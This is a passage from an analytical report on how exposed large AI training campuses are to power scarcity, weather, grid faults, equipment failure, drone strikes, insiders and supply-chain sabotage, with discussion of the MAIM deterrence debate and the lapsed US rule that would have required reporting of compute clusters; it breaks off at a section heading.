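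Power supply may come to limit the number of such sites. If spare grid capacity runs out in 2027, as SemiAnalysis expects, on-site plants will have to supply well over half of new US data centers from 2028. That would be much harder than anything the industry has done so far. In Live Science's *What's the biggest bottleneck to building better AI?*, Sampsa Samila of IESE Business School in Barcelona says there is enough energy overall, but too little reliable capacity at the right place and time.

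### Why scarcity can favor large or small sites

Generating power on site favors very large campuses, because many of the costs hardly depend on size. A planned Texas campus has contracted for 150 million cubic feet of gas a day, enough for about 750 megawatts of engines. At that rate, a pipeline the size of Entergy's could fuel about 5 gigawatts. Once a developer has paid for the pipeline and hired the engineers, adding turbines is easier than starting over elsewhere. The initial cost also shuts out smaller companies. A $5 billion plant needs a rich owner or a tenant with good enough credit to satisfy a bank, and only a few AI developers and cloud companies qualify.

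Grid power can favor smaller sites because spare capacity is scattered. A network that would overload with another 1,000 megawatts may still have room for 100. Air permits can also favor smaller sites. At an illustrative emission rate of 0.1 grams of nitrogen oxides per kilowatt-hour, a gas plant running all year reaches the federal limit of 250 tons at about 259 megawatts. Developers therefore have a reason to stay below that size, though regulators may count neighboring plants as one. The Texas law's 75-megawatt threshold and Ohio's 25-megawatt threshold give developers further reason to build small.

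Smaller sites are good enough for inference and many experiments, but they suit the largest training runs only if a developer can make distant sites work together. Epoch AI has described how a 10-gigawatt run could be spread over a dozen sites, but it expects developers to build multi-gigawatt campuses first.

Neither effect clearly dominated in 2026. The five largest campuses' share of the world's working AI capacity rose by no more than the likely error in the estimates. A shift to on-site gas would probably raise that share, and several developers are already planning self-powered campuses of more than 5 gigawatts in Texas. Flexible grid connections would tend to lower it, but the rules for them in PJM's territory are still unsettled.

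## Assessing exposure to weather, grid faults and equipment failure

When a campus fails during a training run, the developer loses the work done since it last saved the model. Training then stops until the developer can repair the site or move the job. Because sites with a gigawatt of power are scarce, a replacement site will probably be smaller.

A saved copy, or *checkpoint*, contains the model's parameters and the running averages that the training software uses to adjust them, so training can resume where it stopped. For a run planned to last 90 days:

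Finish day = t + d + (90 − t + s) × N ÷ M

Here t is the number of days completed before the failure, d is the number needed to restart elsewhere, and s is the number of days of work since the last checkpoint. N is the original computing capacity and M is the replacement capacity.

As a hypothetical example, suppose a run on 400,000 H100e loses its campus on day one and moves to 265,000 H100e that are free elsewhere. Even if the move is instant, the run takes 90 × 400,000 ÷ 265,000, or about 136 days. Later failures cost less:

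| Days completed before failure | Finish day, instant move | Delay (days) | Longest repair worth waiting for if moving takes a week (days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 | 46 | 53 |
| 45 | 113 | 23 | 30 |
| 80 | 95 | 5 | 12 |

With hourly checkpoints, a failure loses at most an hour of work, or 0.05 percent of the run, so nearly all the delay comes from the replacement being smaller. A partial failure may not justify moving the run. If one of eight equal buildings burned down on day one, the other seven could finish in 103 days.

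### Weather and other natural hazards

For American sites, an analyst can start with the National Risk Index of the Federal Emergency Management Agency, which covers 18 hazards county by county. It estimates losses as follows:

Expected annual loss = exposure × annual frequency × historical loss ratio

Exposure is the value of what a hazard could damage, and the loss ratio is the share of that value that past events destroyed. The five largest campuses are in Shelby County, Tennessee (Colossus 2); St. Joseph County, Indiana (New Carlisle); Taylor County, Texas (Abilene); Licking County, Ohio (Prometheus); and Fayette County, Georgia (Fairwater Atlanta). A county's overall rating is a poor guide to a campus's risk, because populous counties score high simply by having more to lose. The property data may also predate the campus and so leave out its value. The Abilene site alone cost about $31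 billion at Epoch AI's standard rate. It is better to take only the hazard frequencies from the index and combine them with the campus's own value and likely delay.

None of the five campuses is near the Gulf coast. Meta's Hyperion site is in Louisiana but nearly 200 miles inland, so storm surge is not a concern there. Hurricanes can still bring heavy rain that far north and damage the transmission lines and gas equipment that supply the site. In 2021 Hurricane Ida knocked out all eight transmission lines into New Orleans.

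Tornadoes are more violent but rarely hit any given place. If, for illustration, each year brought four strong tornadoes per 100,000 square kilometers, each with a track 20 kilometers long and 0.3 kilometers wide, a campus two kilometers across would have a yearly chance of about 20 × (0.3 + 2) × 4 ÷ 100,000, or 0.18 percent, of being hit. For a 90-day run the chance is about 1 in 2,200. With the 46-day delay in the example, the expected loss is about half an hour.

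In early 2026, winter weather disrupted liquid-cooling equipment at Abilene, a leading campus, and took several buildings offline for multiple days, Tom's Hardware reports. TechRadar's *Oracle and OpenAI drop plans for mega Stargate AI US data center* adds that the outage damaged relations between OpenAI and Crusoe, the site's operator. Only two of the eight planned buildings were running training and inference at about that time, so some of the affected buildings may not have been in service yet. Neither outlet says whether the outage interrupted a training run.

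Severe cold can also cut off backup power. Rep. Arrington's office (2025) describes an on-site gas plant at Abilene as backup in place of diesel generators. Diesel is stored on site, but gas has to arrive by pipeline, and in February 2021 a winter storm froze gas wells and power plants across Texas. Lockwood, who keeps public notes on supercomputers, lists the plant's planned capacity as 360.5 megawatts, about a third of what the campus could draw by November 2026.

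Heat and drought usually give more warning. Cooling towers evaporate water, and removing 210 megawatts of heat, roughly the full load of the Google building in Omaha described earlier, takes about 2 million gallons a day by evaporation alone. Abilene instead circulates water in a closed loop, and Arrington's office puts its use at about 12,625 gallons per building per year. Dry cooling makes a campus less dependent on rain but more sensitive to hot weather. If the coolant is at 45°C, a rise in air temperature from 25 to 35°C roughly halves the heat the same equipment can remove. The operator then has to run chillers, which use more power, or slow the chips.

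Memphis is also near the New Madrid seismic zone, which produced several very strong earthquakes in 1811 and 1812. An earthquake could damage both Colossus campuses at once, which a single tornado is unlikely to do.

### Fires and routine equipment failures

The batteries that protect a data center from power cuts can start fires. In September 2025 a lithium-ion battery caught fire at the South Korean government's data center in Daejeon while workers were moving backup batteries. The fire took more than 600 government systems offline and destroyed a shared drive with about 858 terabytes of civil servants' files, which had no copy elsewhere. An AI developer could lose a model the same way if it kept every checkpoint on one campus.

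Separate buildings limit damage only if they don't depend on each other. In 2021, a fire at the cloud company OVHcloud's Strasbourg site destroyed one building and spread to part of a second. Two others survived, but the company had to switch them off as well.

Small failures are much more frequent. While training a Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, one every three hours. At the same failure rate per chip, a job on 400,000 H100s would stop every 7.6 minutes. Saving more often limits the work lost at each stop, but each save also takes time. A standard approximation for the best interval is:

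Interval = √(2 × time per save × average time between failures)

If a save pauses training for 10 seconds, the best interval between saves is about 8 minutes for Meta's cluster and 95 seconds for the larger one. Saving and repeating lost work would take up about 4 percent of the smaller cluster's time and 21 percent of the larger one's, not counting restarts. Developers therefore need software that replaces a failed server while the rest keep working. Without it, a very large run would lose far more time, on average, to routine failures than to tornadoes.

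### How campuses and the grid disturb each other

A fault lasting less than a tenth of a second can cause data centers to disconnect from the grid for hours. On 10 July 2024, a lightning arrester failed on a 230-kilovolt line in Virginia. *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*, a report by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes what followed. Automatic switches repeatedly reconnected the line, causing six faults in 82 seconds. Each lasted between 42 and 66 milliseconds, and the voltage nearby fell to between 25 and 40 percent of normal.

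The utility's equipment cleared every fault correctly, but about 1,500 megawatts of data-center load switched to backup power. About 1,260 megawatts of that switched at the third voltage dip, which came within 16 seconds of the first. Some data centers have controls that count dips and, typically after three in a minute, keep the site on backup until someone reconnects it by hand.

A sudden drop in demand leaves generators producing more than users consume, so frequency and voltage rise. The effects in 2024 were mild, with frequency peaking at 60.047 hertz against a normal 60. On 22 July 2026, after another line fault in Northern Virginia, 2,970 megawatts of data-center load disconnected, which raised the voltage and caused another 1,099 megawatts to disconnect. PJM puts the overall loss at about 3,800 megawatts, the largest such event it has seen, and says reliability was not significantly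 affected. PJM returned to within its control limit in nine minutes, and NERC allows 30.

PJM says data centers are too sensitive to voltage and disconnect too early. Shalin Savalia, an Amazon engineer, argues in POWER's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that the problem in 2024 was that nobody had designed the dip counters and the line's automatic switches to work together. He wants data centers to stop using such counters and utilities to publish their switching sequences. Both explanations can be right, since less sensitive equipment would not have reacted to the early dips and better coordination would have shortened the outage.

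These events involved many data centers, but New Carlisle, at about 1,240 megawatts, could by itself cause one nearly as large as the 2024 event. Training can continue through a disconnection if backup power carries the whole load. A campus with less backup would have to stop part of the job once its batteries ran down.

A training run can also disturb the grid when nothing has failed, because its chips all pause at once to exchange results. *EasyRider* (2026) reports that an H100's power falls by 80 percent almost instantly during these pauses. An H100 uses up to 700 watts, so if 400,000 of them paused at exactly the same moment, demand would fall by 224 megawatts. This is consistent with *Switching-Reference Voltage Control for Distribution Systems with AI-Training Data Centers* (2026), which describes swings of up to hundreds of megawatts within seconds.

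Power draw also changes abruptly when a job starts, saves a checkpoint or crashes. According to *Active Filter Design for Buffering Datacenter-Scale Power Fluctuations from Training AI* (2026), these changes can make generator shafts twist back and forth at their natural frequency, which can damage them. *From Barrier to Bridge* (2026) warns of faster wear on turbine shafts.

Swings in power demand are harder to absorb on a campus that generates its own power. A swing of 224 megawatts was 0.2 percent of PJM's demand on the morning of the July 2026 event, but it would be 19 percent of the output of a 1,200-megawatt on-site plant. Batteries can smooth these swings, and the *EasyRider* prototype, a power supply for a single rack, spreads each drop over tens of seconds. Large swings are therefore partly a design choice, and a well-buffered campus could draw power from the grid much more steadily.

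NERC's recent findings suggest that grid planners are poorly prepared. Its *Large Loads Action Plan Q2 2026 Update* (2026) describes load drops and oscillations so fast that operators have little or no time to respond. The American Public Power Association reports that two drops in 2025 exceeded 1,000 megawatts and many more exceeded 100. SAN's *Officials issue their highest alert yet on data centers’ electricity demand* cites a NERC finding that grid models could not predict how 77 percent of 33,282 megawatts of operating data-center load would behave in a disturbance.

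In May 2026 NERC issued its highest level of alert, *Computational Load Modeling, Studies, Instrumentation, Commissioning, Operations, Protection, and Control*. NERC calls on utilities and grid operators to take seven steps, including recording how data centers respond to faults and testing new data centers with the computers running. It also asks planners to find out what each site is for, such as AI training or inference, and to review a site again if its use changes significantly. Grid companies had to report on their progress by August, but NERC cannot penalize them for ignoring the recommendations.

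In July 2026, FERC ordered NERC to propose mandatory reliability standards by the end of the year (POWER, *FERC Orders Mandatory NERC Reliability Standards*). The draft that passed NERC's final ballot in October covers computing loads of 50 megawatts or more connected at 100 kilovolts or above (Walton, 2026, *Reliability standards for AI data centers, crypto miners move closer to adoption*). NERC and PJM sent separate proposals to federal regulators in November (Patel, 2026, *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*).

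NERC's first standards will not include a *ride-through* requirement, which sets the minimum disturbance a data center must tolerate without disconnecting. PJM expects that requirement in 2027. PJM's own November proposal includes ride-through provisions meant to prevent a repeat of the July event, according to The Vanguard USA's *PJM Files Fast Energization Plan for Large Loads at FERC*. Texas has had ride-through rules since August 2026.

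### Protecting a site and recovering a run

When grid power fails, batteries usually take over instantly and last until backup generators start. The cooling pumps also need backup, since the chips soon overheat without them. Full backup benefits a business serving customers more than a training run, which can resume from a checkpoint after a day's outage and finish about a day late. This may be one reason the largest AI campuses increasingly install less backup capacity than their peak load. The grid may also need those generators in an emergency. A federal order in October 2026 let PJM call on backup generation as a last resort, according to T&D World's *Largest US Grid Operator PJM Triggers ‘Maximum Gen Alert’*.

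Transformers are harder to replace than servers, because a new large one takes more than two years to arrive. If a campus needs five transformers and has a sixth as a spare, one failure causes only a short interruption. Without the spare, the same failure could remove a fifth of the site's power until a replacement arrives.

Copies of the model are easy to keep at another site. At a typical 14 bytes per parameter, a checkpoint of a trillion-parameter model takes up 14 terabytes, which a 100-gigabit-per-second link can send to another region in about 19 minutes. An off-site copy preserves the training progress, but the developer still needs chips to continue the run.

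Cloud companies protect a service by running copies of it at several sites. If ten equal sites share the traffic and one fails, the other nine can take over with 11 percent more work each. Users may notice nothing, because each request is independent. But a training run is one job whose chips depend on each other, and Crusoe (2025) plans a single network for all eight buildings at Abilene. To protect the run equally well, the developer would need a second campus of the same size, either idle or doing interruptible work.

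At the end of 2025, OpenAI's largest known campus, Fairwater Atlanta, had 370,000 H100 equivalents (H100e), and its next largest, Abilene, had 250,000. If a 90-day run using all of Atlanta had moved to Abilene on day one, it would have taken about 133 days, even though OpenAI had 1.74 million H100e in total. xAI's capacity was more concentrated, but it had two campuses with 280,000 H100e each, so a run could have moved from one to the other without slowing down. If an earthquake had disabled both, xAI would have had only about 55,000 H100e left, and a 90-day run planned for one full campus would have taken about 458 days.

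## Assessing exposure to attack and sabotage

Unlike a storm, an attacker can pick several targets and hit them on the same day. Backup plans that assume one failure at a time may then not work, as Amazon and its customers found in March 2026.

### The strikes on Amazon's data centers

Before dawn on 1 March 2026, a day after the United States and Israel began bombing Iran, Iranian drones hit two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centers in the United Arab Emirates. Another drone landed near an AWS site in Bahrain and damaged it. Chan (2026), in *Iran's revenge*, quotes AWS as reporting structural damage, disrupted power delivery and, in some cases, water damage from firefighting. Banks, payment companies and a ride-hailing service in the Gulf had outages.

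AWS divides each of its regions into *availability zones*. A zone is one or more data centers with their own power, cooling and network connections, and the zones in a region are at most 100 kilometers apart. If one fails, the others are supposed to take over. The UAE region had three zones, and Tom's Hardware's *Iranian drone strikes hit three AWS data centers* reports that the strikes took two of the zones offline.

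The usual redundancy could not cope with the loss of two zones out of three. If three equal zones share the work and one fails, each of the other two has to do 50 percent more, which they can manage if they normally run at no more than two-thirds of capacity. If two fail, the last zone has to do three times its usual work. It could do so only if all three normally ran at a third of capacity or less, and most customers would not pay for so much idle equipment.

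The design also relies on zones failing independently. If each had a 1 percent chance of a long outage in any year, the chance of two or more having one in the same year would be about 0.03 percent. That calculation does not hold if an enemy attacks several zones at once.

Recovery took far longer than the first reports suggested. By 3 March AWS said it was making progress at the UAE sites, but later strikes did more damage in Bahrain. The table shows the status of both regions over time, using AWS statements in Arab News' *Amazon says restoring damaged Middle East cloud operations to take months* and Khaleej Times' *Amazon AWS unable to restore access to Bahrain* (2026).

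| Date in 2026 | Bahrain | UAE |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March | One zone damaged | Two of three zones offline |
| April | Second zone disrupted, whole region unavailable | Still disrupted |
| 30 April | Restoration expected to take several months | The same |
| 15 September | Access cannot be restored, next update in early 2027 | One zone cannot be restored, work continues on the other two |

Neither region had fully recovered 198 days after the first strikes. Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to quit Middle East data centers* quotes a September AWS notice that lists all three UAE zones as affected, one more than the March reports did.

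Customers with data elsewhere did much better. Most customers in Bahrain moved their work to other regions after the first zone failed and before the second did. AWS said it had tried every way to recover what remained. Customers are responsible for their own remote backups, as TeleGeography's *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions* notes, so anyone whose only copy was in Bahrain or in the lost UAE zone could not get it back.

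These were general cloud facilities, whose customers could move to another region one by one. A training run on a single campus has no second zone to move to, and a 198-day outage would last more than twice as long as the 90-day run in the earlier calculation.

### Strikes on Russian AI supercomputers

The closest precedent for an attack on training capacity came seven months later. On 8 October 2026, a Ukrainian drone attack started a fire at a data center in Sasovo, southeast of Moscow, owned by Yandex, Russia's leading internet company. The site has tens of thousands of servers and two of the three supercomputers that Yandex uses to develop its AI model, according to Cyprus Mail's *Russia’s Yandex says unclear whether data centre can be restored* (2026). Drones damaged a second Yandex facility the next day and a third, in Vladimir, on 11 October (Cybernews, *Drone attack takes another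 Yandex data center offline*, 2026). The third supercomputer was in Vladimir, so within four days drones had hit both sites that housed these machines.

The extent of the damage to the machines is uncertain. When Yandex reported the Sasovo fire, it had not said whether they were damaged. Specialists quoted in Meduza's *Ukrainian strikes on Yandex’s data centers could set back Russia’s AI development* (2026) think that fire and smoke probably caused serious damage to all three. They estimate that cleaning could take months and replacing the Nvidia chips could take years, partly because sanctions keep Yandex from buying new Nvidia hardware. An American developer could order replacements, but it would have to compete with other buyers for them.

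Ukraine's motive is also unclear. The Sasovo data center shares a former factory site with a machine-tool maker that supplies defense companies, and Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's Yandex data centers housing two top supercomputers* says either could have been the target. But President Volodymyr Zelenskyy described Ukraine's strikes as a response in kind to Russian attacks on Ukrainian data centers. Those attacks had hit facilities of at least eight Ukrainian companies since 23 September.

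### The threat against Stargate UAE

Iran has also threatened an AI campus by name. On 3 April 2026 Ebrahim Zolfaghari, a brigadier general in Iran's Revolutionary Guard, released a video promising the "complete and utter annihilation" of Stargate UAE, a planned one-gigawatt cluster for OpenAI in Abu Dhabi that will cost about $30 billion. According to The Next Web's *Iran threatens to destroy OpenAI’s $30bn Stargate data centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026), Iran would attack if the United States carried out President Trump's threat to bomb Iranian power and desalination plants.

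Iran had not acted on the threat by 6 April. *UAE revises AI data center plan after Iranian attacks, sources say*, a September Reuters report carried by The Straits Times, reports that construction of the first phase was continuing and mentions no strike on the site. These facts do not show whether the threat influenced American decisions or whether Iran could have carried it out.

The video included a map purportedly showing the campus's location, which had not been public. Two people familiar with the matter later confirmed the location to Reuters. Keeping an address secret evidently does little to protect a building site of several square kilometers.

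The UAE responded by reconsidering the design of Stargate UAE, which was to be part of a five-gigawatt campus covering 26 square kilometers. Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*, estimates that the campus could use electricity equal to a quarter of the country's present demand. Reuters' sources now expect most of the project to be spread over several locations. They also describe plans for drone and missile interceptors, electronic jamming, blast-resistant concrete, extra backup power and cooling, and some underground construction. G42, the Emirati company leading the project, says that work is proceeding as planned.

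### What the cases imply for American campuses

These attacks are better evidence of what a strike can do than of how likely one is in Texas or Ohio. In both wars the attacker was already fighting and had the target within range. No foreign state has struck a data center in the United States, and doing so would risk war with a nuclear power. The likelihood of an attack also depends on the target's military value. Iran's Revolutionary Guard said it had targeted the Bahrain site because AWS hosts US military work there. AWS declined to comment on that claim, but *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain* (Kahn, 2026) notes that the US military runs some of its work on AWS, including intelligence tasks that use Anthropic's Claude. Under the laws of war, a civilian building can become a lawful target if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it offers a definite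 military advantage. An AI campus that also serves the armed forces may therefore lose some of its legal protection in a conflict.

The consequences apply more readily to American sites, because the strikes caused fire, water and power damage in buildings much like those in the United States. Repairs took more than half a year. AWS protects its sites with guards, fences, cameras and alarms, which are meant to keep out intruders on the ground. Zachary Kallenborn, who studies such risks at King's College London, told Kahn that "basically no one is thinking about these risks in a systematic way."

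In the United States, violence linked to data centers has so far been much smaller in scale and mostly directed at people. Exame's *O sentimento anti-IA pode se tornar uma nova fonte de terrorismo?* (2026) summarizes a study by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, of two attacks in April 2026. Someone fired 13 shots at the door of an Indianapolis councilman who had supported a data center, and left a note opposing such projects. Four days later, a man threw a firebomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then went to the company's headquarters and threatened to burn it down. Nobody died, and the CSIS researchers found no coordinated campaign, but they think opposition to AI could become a motive for terrorism.

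Threats are more common than attacks. World Journal's *反對數據中心抗議行動升溫* (2026) reports that a CNN review of more than 100 police reports found dozens of threats against data centers or local officials, few of which led to violence. Thousands of workers had to leave a construction site in Eagle Mountain, Utah, after a bomb threat in April, and again after another a month later. A hoax like this can delay construction by a day, but it would hardly affect a training run unless the operator had to shut the computers down.

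Foreign governments may prefer to attack through computer networks. US agencies have assessed that Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state-sponsored group, infiltrated the networks of American critical infrastructure so that it could disrupt that infrastructure in a crisis. The assessment is about infrastructure in general, but a campus that depends on a local utility is also exposed to attacks on that utility.

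### Who may stop a drone, and who would answer the call

A campus owner in the United States cannot legally shoot down or jam a drone flying over the site. Federal law treats drones as aircraft and makes it a crime to destroy one, and communications law forbids private jamming. The owner can install cameras and other sensors, but using some equipment that intercepts a drone's radio signals may violate wiretapping law.

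Congress has authorized the departments of Defense, Energy, Justice and Homeland Security to disable drones, each for particular sites or missions. In December 2025 it extended this power to state and local police through the SAFER SKIES Act, part of the annual defense bill. Officers first need federal training and may use only approved equipment. The law covers threats to critical infrastructure, so trained local police could in principle protect a campus. They might not arrive in time, however, because a drone can cross a site in a few minutes. The risk is also domestic. In June 2026 federal prosecutors charged five people over an alleged plot to use explosive drones and snipers at a White House event (Soisson, 2026, *5 accused in alleged drone and sniper plot*).

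Local police would probably also be first to respond to an attack on the ground. Police1's *Protecting America's data centers is becoming a local policing challenge*, an opinion piece by a writer with decades of experience in policing and national security, criticizes companies for discussing jobs, taxes and water with a county but often not emergencies. It proposes that police, firefighters and the operator agree beforehand on who can authorize entry, who knows which services depend on the site, and how to share information without exposing customers' data. These preparations are inexpensive and would also help in an ordinary fire.

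Federal policy has focused on government computing. The White House's July 2025 AI Action Plan called for technical standards for the high-security AI data centers that military and intelligence agencies would use. A commercial campus that trains a frontier model but holds no government secrets does not have to meet such standards.

### Insiders and supply chains

Employees and suppliers can sabotage or spy on a data center without breaking in. Gladstone AI, a consultancy that had earlier reported on AI risks for the US State Department, examined both threats in *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025). Its researchers interviewed data center operators and security officials, and visited a leading company's facility with former special forces members. They concluded that every major American AI data center was vulnerable to Chinese espionage, and that relatively cheap sabotage could disable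 one for months.

The report claims that attackers had stolen intellectual property from an AI data center of a top US technology company, and that an attack on a single component of a similar site would have shut the whole facility down for months if it had succeeded. Readers can't check either claim, because the public version names neither the companies nor the component and omits other details for security reasons. Leaving these out is defensible, since publishing a weak point helps attackers, but readers then have to trust a company that advises on these risks about the cost and duration of the possible damage.

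The supply-chain argument depends less on secret evidence. Many components of American data centers come from China or have no quick substitute. A hostile supplier could tamper with a part or simply delay delivery, and a delay would force the buyer into the usual long queue for a replacement. Spare parts and a second supplier help with both problems, while inspecting parts on arrival helps only with tampering, and only if the inspectors know what to look for.

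Mohamed Al Kuwaiti, who heads cyber security for the UAE government, would extend protection to substations, cable routes and "every vendor with remote access to its systems" (Khaleej Times' *UAE’s AI build-out depends on a united approach* (2026)). Vendor access is hard to manage on a campus with a separate chip owner, operator and developer, because each hires its own staff and contractors. Even a careful developer may know little about the people who maintain the cooling system.

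Operators usually protect against insiders by limiting what any one person can do. They can vet staff, require a second person to approve critical changes, keep logs that administrators cannot alter, and give maintenance contractors access only for the duration of a job. A developer can also test saved copies of a model during training. If someone has quietly corrupted the run, the developer can return to the last good copy and lose days of work instead of months.

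Protecting a model's weights (its learned parameters) from theft sometimes conflicts with protecting them from sabotage. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) recommends keeping all copies on a small number of closely monitored systems and reducing the number of people with access. But recovering from a fire or physical attack requires a copy in another region. One or two well-guarded distant copies meet both needs fairly well, while a copy at every site a developer rents would make theft much easier.

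### Sabotage as a deterrent

Some strategists see the vulnerability of AI campuses as a possible source of stability. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, make this argument in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). In their view, a state with sole control of *superintelligence*, AI far more capable than people at nearly all intellectual tasks, could dominate its rivals, and a state that lost control of such a system could endanger everyone. Rivals therefore have a strong reason to stop any such project before it succeeds.

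*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that rival governments have the means to sabotage a frontier AI project because it needs large, visible facilities that are easier to disrupt than to protect. Their options range from spying, covert interference and open cyberattacks to physical strikes and wider conflict. A government that expects rivals to escalate in this way should see little point in racing for dominance. The paper calls the result *Mutual Assured AI Malfunction*, or MAIM, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already roughly describes relations between the leading AI powers.

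The comparison with nuclear weapons has limits. Nuclear deterrence threatens to punish an attack after it happens, while MAIM mainly threatens to make the project fail. How well that works depends on how reliable the sabotage is. Suppose a state would gain G if its project succeeded and lose L if rivals stopped it, and that sabotage works with probability s. Racing is worthwhile if:

(1 − s) × G > s × L

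If the gain from success equals the loss from sabotage, sabotage deters when its chance of working is above 50 percent. If the gain is nine times the loss, that chance must be above 90 percent. The paper describes superintelligence as an enormous prize, which makes its condition for deterrence harder to meet.

Critics doubt that rivals would know when to act. Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, in *Mutual Sabotage of AI Probably Won't Work* (2025), point out that a missile launch is a clear event, while AI progress is gradual and mostly hidden. Satellite images can show that a campus has a million chips, but not whether those chips are training a dangerous model. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns to halt the development of superintelligence, argues in *Refining MAIM* (2025) that the trigger for action needs to be clearer and come earlier, because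 a state that waits for obvious danger may be too late.

In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja reply to the critics by arguing that deterrence has often worked without exact red lines and that governments can clarify theirs by talking to each other. Their most important proposed trigger is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems carry out AI research with little or no human involvement. They expect spies to supply much of the information that satellites cannot, since a large project has many employees and a lot of internal communication to intercept. This is plausible for a company of several thousand people, but espionage produces uncertain and sometimes false reports, and a strike based on a false one could start a war.

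Escalation is the more serious worry. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, question the nuclear comparison in *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025). A government whose campus has just been hit may not see the attack as a limited act of arms control. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends agreeing on an escalation ladder in advance, keeping to its lower rungs where possible, and building data centers away from cities so that an attack kills few civilians. It says physical strikes are probably unnecessary. The 2026 strikes provide little evidence on this dispute, because Iran and Ukraine hit data centers in wars that had already begun and neither was trying to stop a superintelligence project.

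A state could also escape the threat by spreading its chips out or protecting them better, as the UAE is planning to do. If a rival had a 90 percent chance of disabling each site, it would disable all of them 59 percent of the time if there were five sites and 35 percent if there were ten. Dispersal would not fully remove the threat, because several rungs of the MAIM ladder involve people and software, which connect sites that are far apart. Large facilities also take years to build, so rivals would see the dispersal coming and might act early, while they still could, which would make the arrangement less stable.

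The United States is more exposed than China to threats that depend on known locations, because it publishes its permits. Analysts have mapped American campuses much more completely than Chinese ones, although foreign intelligence services surely know more than Epoch AI does.

### Whether concentration helps the defender

Guarding one campus costs less than guarding ten smaller ones with the same total capacity. A security budget of half a percent of Abilene's estimated $31 billion cost would be $155 million, or $15.5 million per site if split equally among ten smaller sites. Some defenses, such as a radar or a permanent security team, cost nearly the same whatever the size of the site, so the smaller sites might have to do without them. A single site also has fewer people to vet.

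A developer that concentrates its compute in one well-defended campus can lose all of it in a single successful attack. Suppose an attack has a 10 percent chance of destroying that campus, and a 50 percent chance of destroying each of ten weaker sites that divide the same capacity equally. Attacking the campus destroys 10 percent of the capacity on average, the same as attacking two of the small sites. Attacking one small site destroys 5 percent, and attacking all ten destroys half. In this example, dispersal reduces the expected loss if the attacker can reach only one site, but increases it if the attacker can reach more than two.

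In each war, strikes hit three facilities within days, even though AWS had spread its zones across a region and Yandex had five large data centers. Neither company's sites were far enough apart to keep the spare ones out of the enemy's range. The AWS customers who recovered did so by moving to other regions. For a developer in the United States, a second campus in another state would help little against a hostile power that could reach both, though it would be a good defense against a local attacker or an insider with access to one site.

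A group that wants publicity, or a state that wants to delay a rival's best model, also has more reason to attack a campus with a million chips than a site with a hundred thousand. The attacker spends far less than the defender stands to lose. The analyst quoted by The Next Web on the Gulf asked who would insure a $20 billion facility "that can be taken out by a $5,000 drone". That comparison overstates the gap, because one cheap drone would be very unlikely to destroy a campus of several square kilometers, and it leaves out the drones that defenders stop.

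The best-documented threats to American campuses in 2026 are intruders, hoaxes, insiders and network intrusions. Concentration probably makes it cheaper to defend against the first three, but it increases the loss if a state attacks with long-range weapons. A private owner cannot legally or practically supply the air defenses needed against such an attack. The government would have to provide them, but has so far not done so for commercial AI sites.

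## Writing a rule that makes large clusters report to government

A government that wants to protect or regulate large clusters first has to know where they are and how powerful they are. Between October 2023 and January 2025, the United States came close to making owners report this every quarter. A new president ended the attempt before it produced a final rule, but the drafts show which choices matter and how omitting a few words can greatly change what a rule does.

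### The order and the proposed rule

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on safe and trustworthy AI, on 30 October 2023. Section 4.2 (Federal Register, 2023) directed the Secretary of Commerce to require companies developing powerful general-purpose models to report their training plans, security measures and safety test results. Anyone who acquired, developed or possessed a "large-scale computing cluster" would also have to report its existence, location and total computing power.

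Commerce could write its own technical definition of such a cluster. Until it did, a set of machines counted if it met three conditions:

- The machines were in a single data center.
- Networking of over 100 gigabits per second connected them, either directly or through other machines.
- Their theoretical maximum speed for training AI was 10²⁰ integer or floating-point operations per second.

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president prepare American industry to supply the national defense. Section 705 allows the president to demand reports, take sworn testimony and inspect premises, including to study what American industry can produce. Earlier orders had delegated this power to Commerce, whose Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) regularly surveys defense-related industries. On 26 January 2024, BIS used this power to send a mandatory survey to companies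 it believed were developing or planning such AI models.

On 11 September 2024, BIS proposed turning that single survey into a regular reporting requirement. The proposed rule (Federal Register, 2024) changed the definition of a cluster in several ways.

| | Executive order, October 2023 | Proposed rule, September 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 10²⁰ operations per second | More than 10²⁰, "without sparsity" |
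| Network | Over 100 gigabits per second | Over 300 gigabits per second |
| Location | A single data center | No condition |
| Who reports | Anyone who acquires, develops or possesses a cluster | US persons who acquire, develop or come into possession of one, or plan to within six months |
| Frequency | Not specified | Quarterly |

Under the proposal, a company would have emailed BIS to say that it had a reportable activity. BIS would then have sent questions, which the company would have had to answer within 30 days. The questions had to cover training activities, ownership and protection of model weights, safety tests, and other risks. They did not have to cover a cluster's location or computing power, although the order had required both. BIS could still have asked about them, but a later official could have left them out without breaking the rule.

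Comments on the proposed rule closed on 11 October 2024. Commerce had not issued a final rule by 20 January 2025, when President Donald Trump revoked Biden's order. Three days later, Trump ordered agencies to review their actions under Biden's order and to suspend or rescind any that conflicted with the new policy. No final rule has followed. The draft AI regulation that Commerce withdrew in March 2026 was a separate measure on permits for chip exports, according to Bloomberg Government's *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026).

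According to Steptoe's *BIS Proposes New Reporting Requirements for Advanced AI Models and Computing Clusters*, the proposal rested mainly on the order and the Defense Production Act. The revocation removed only the order, so a future administration could try again under the act. It would need to write a new proposal, because the old one takes its duties and several definitions from the revoked order.

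### What the threshold catches

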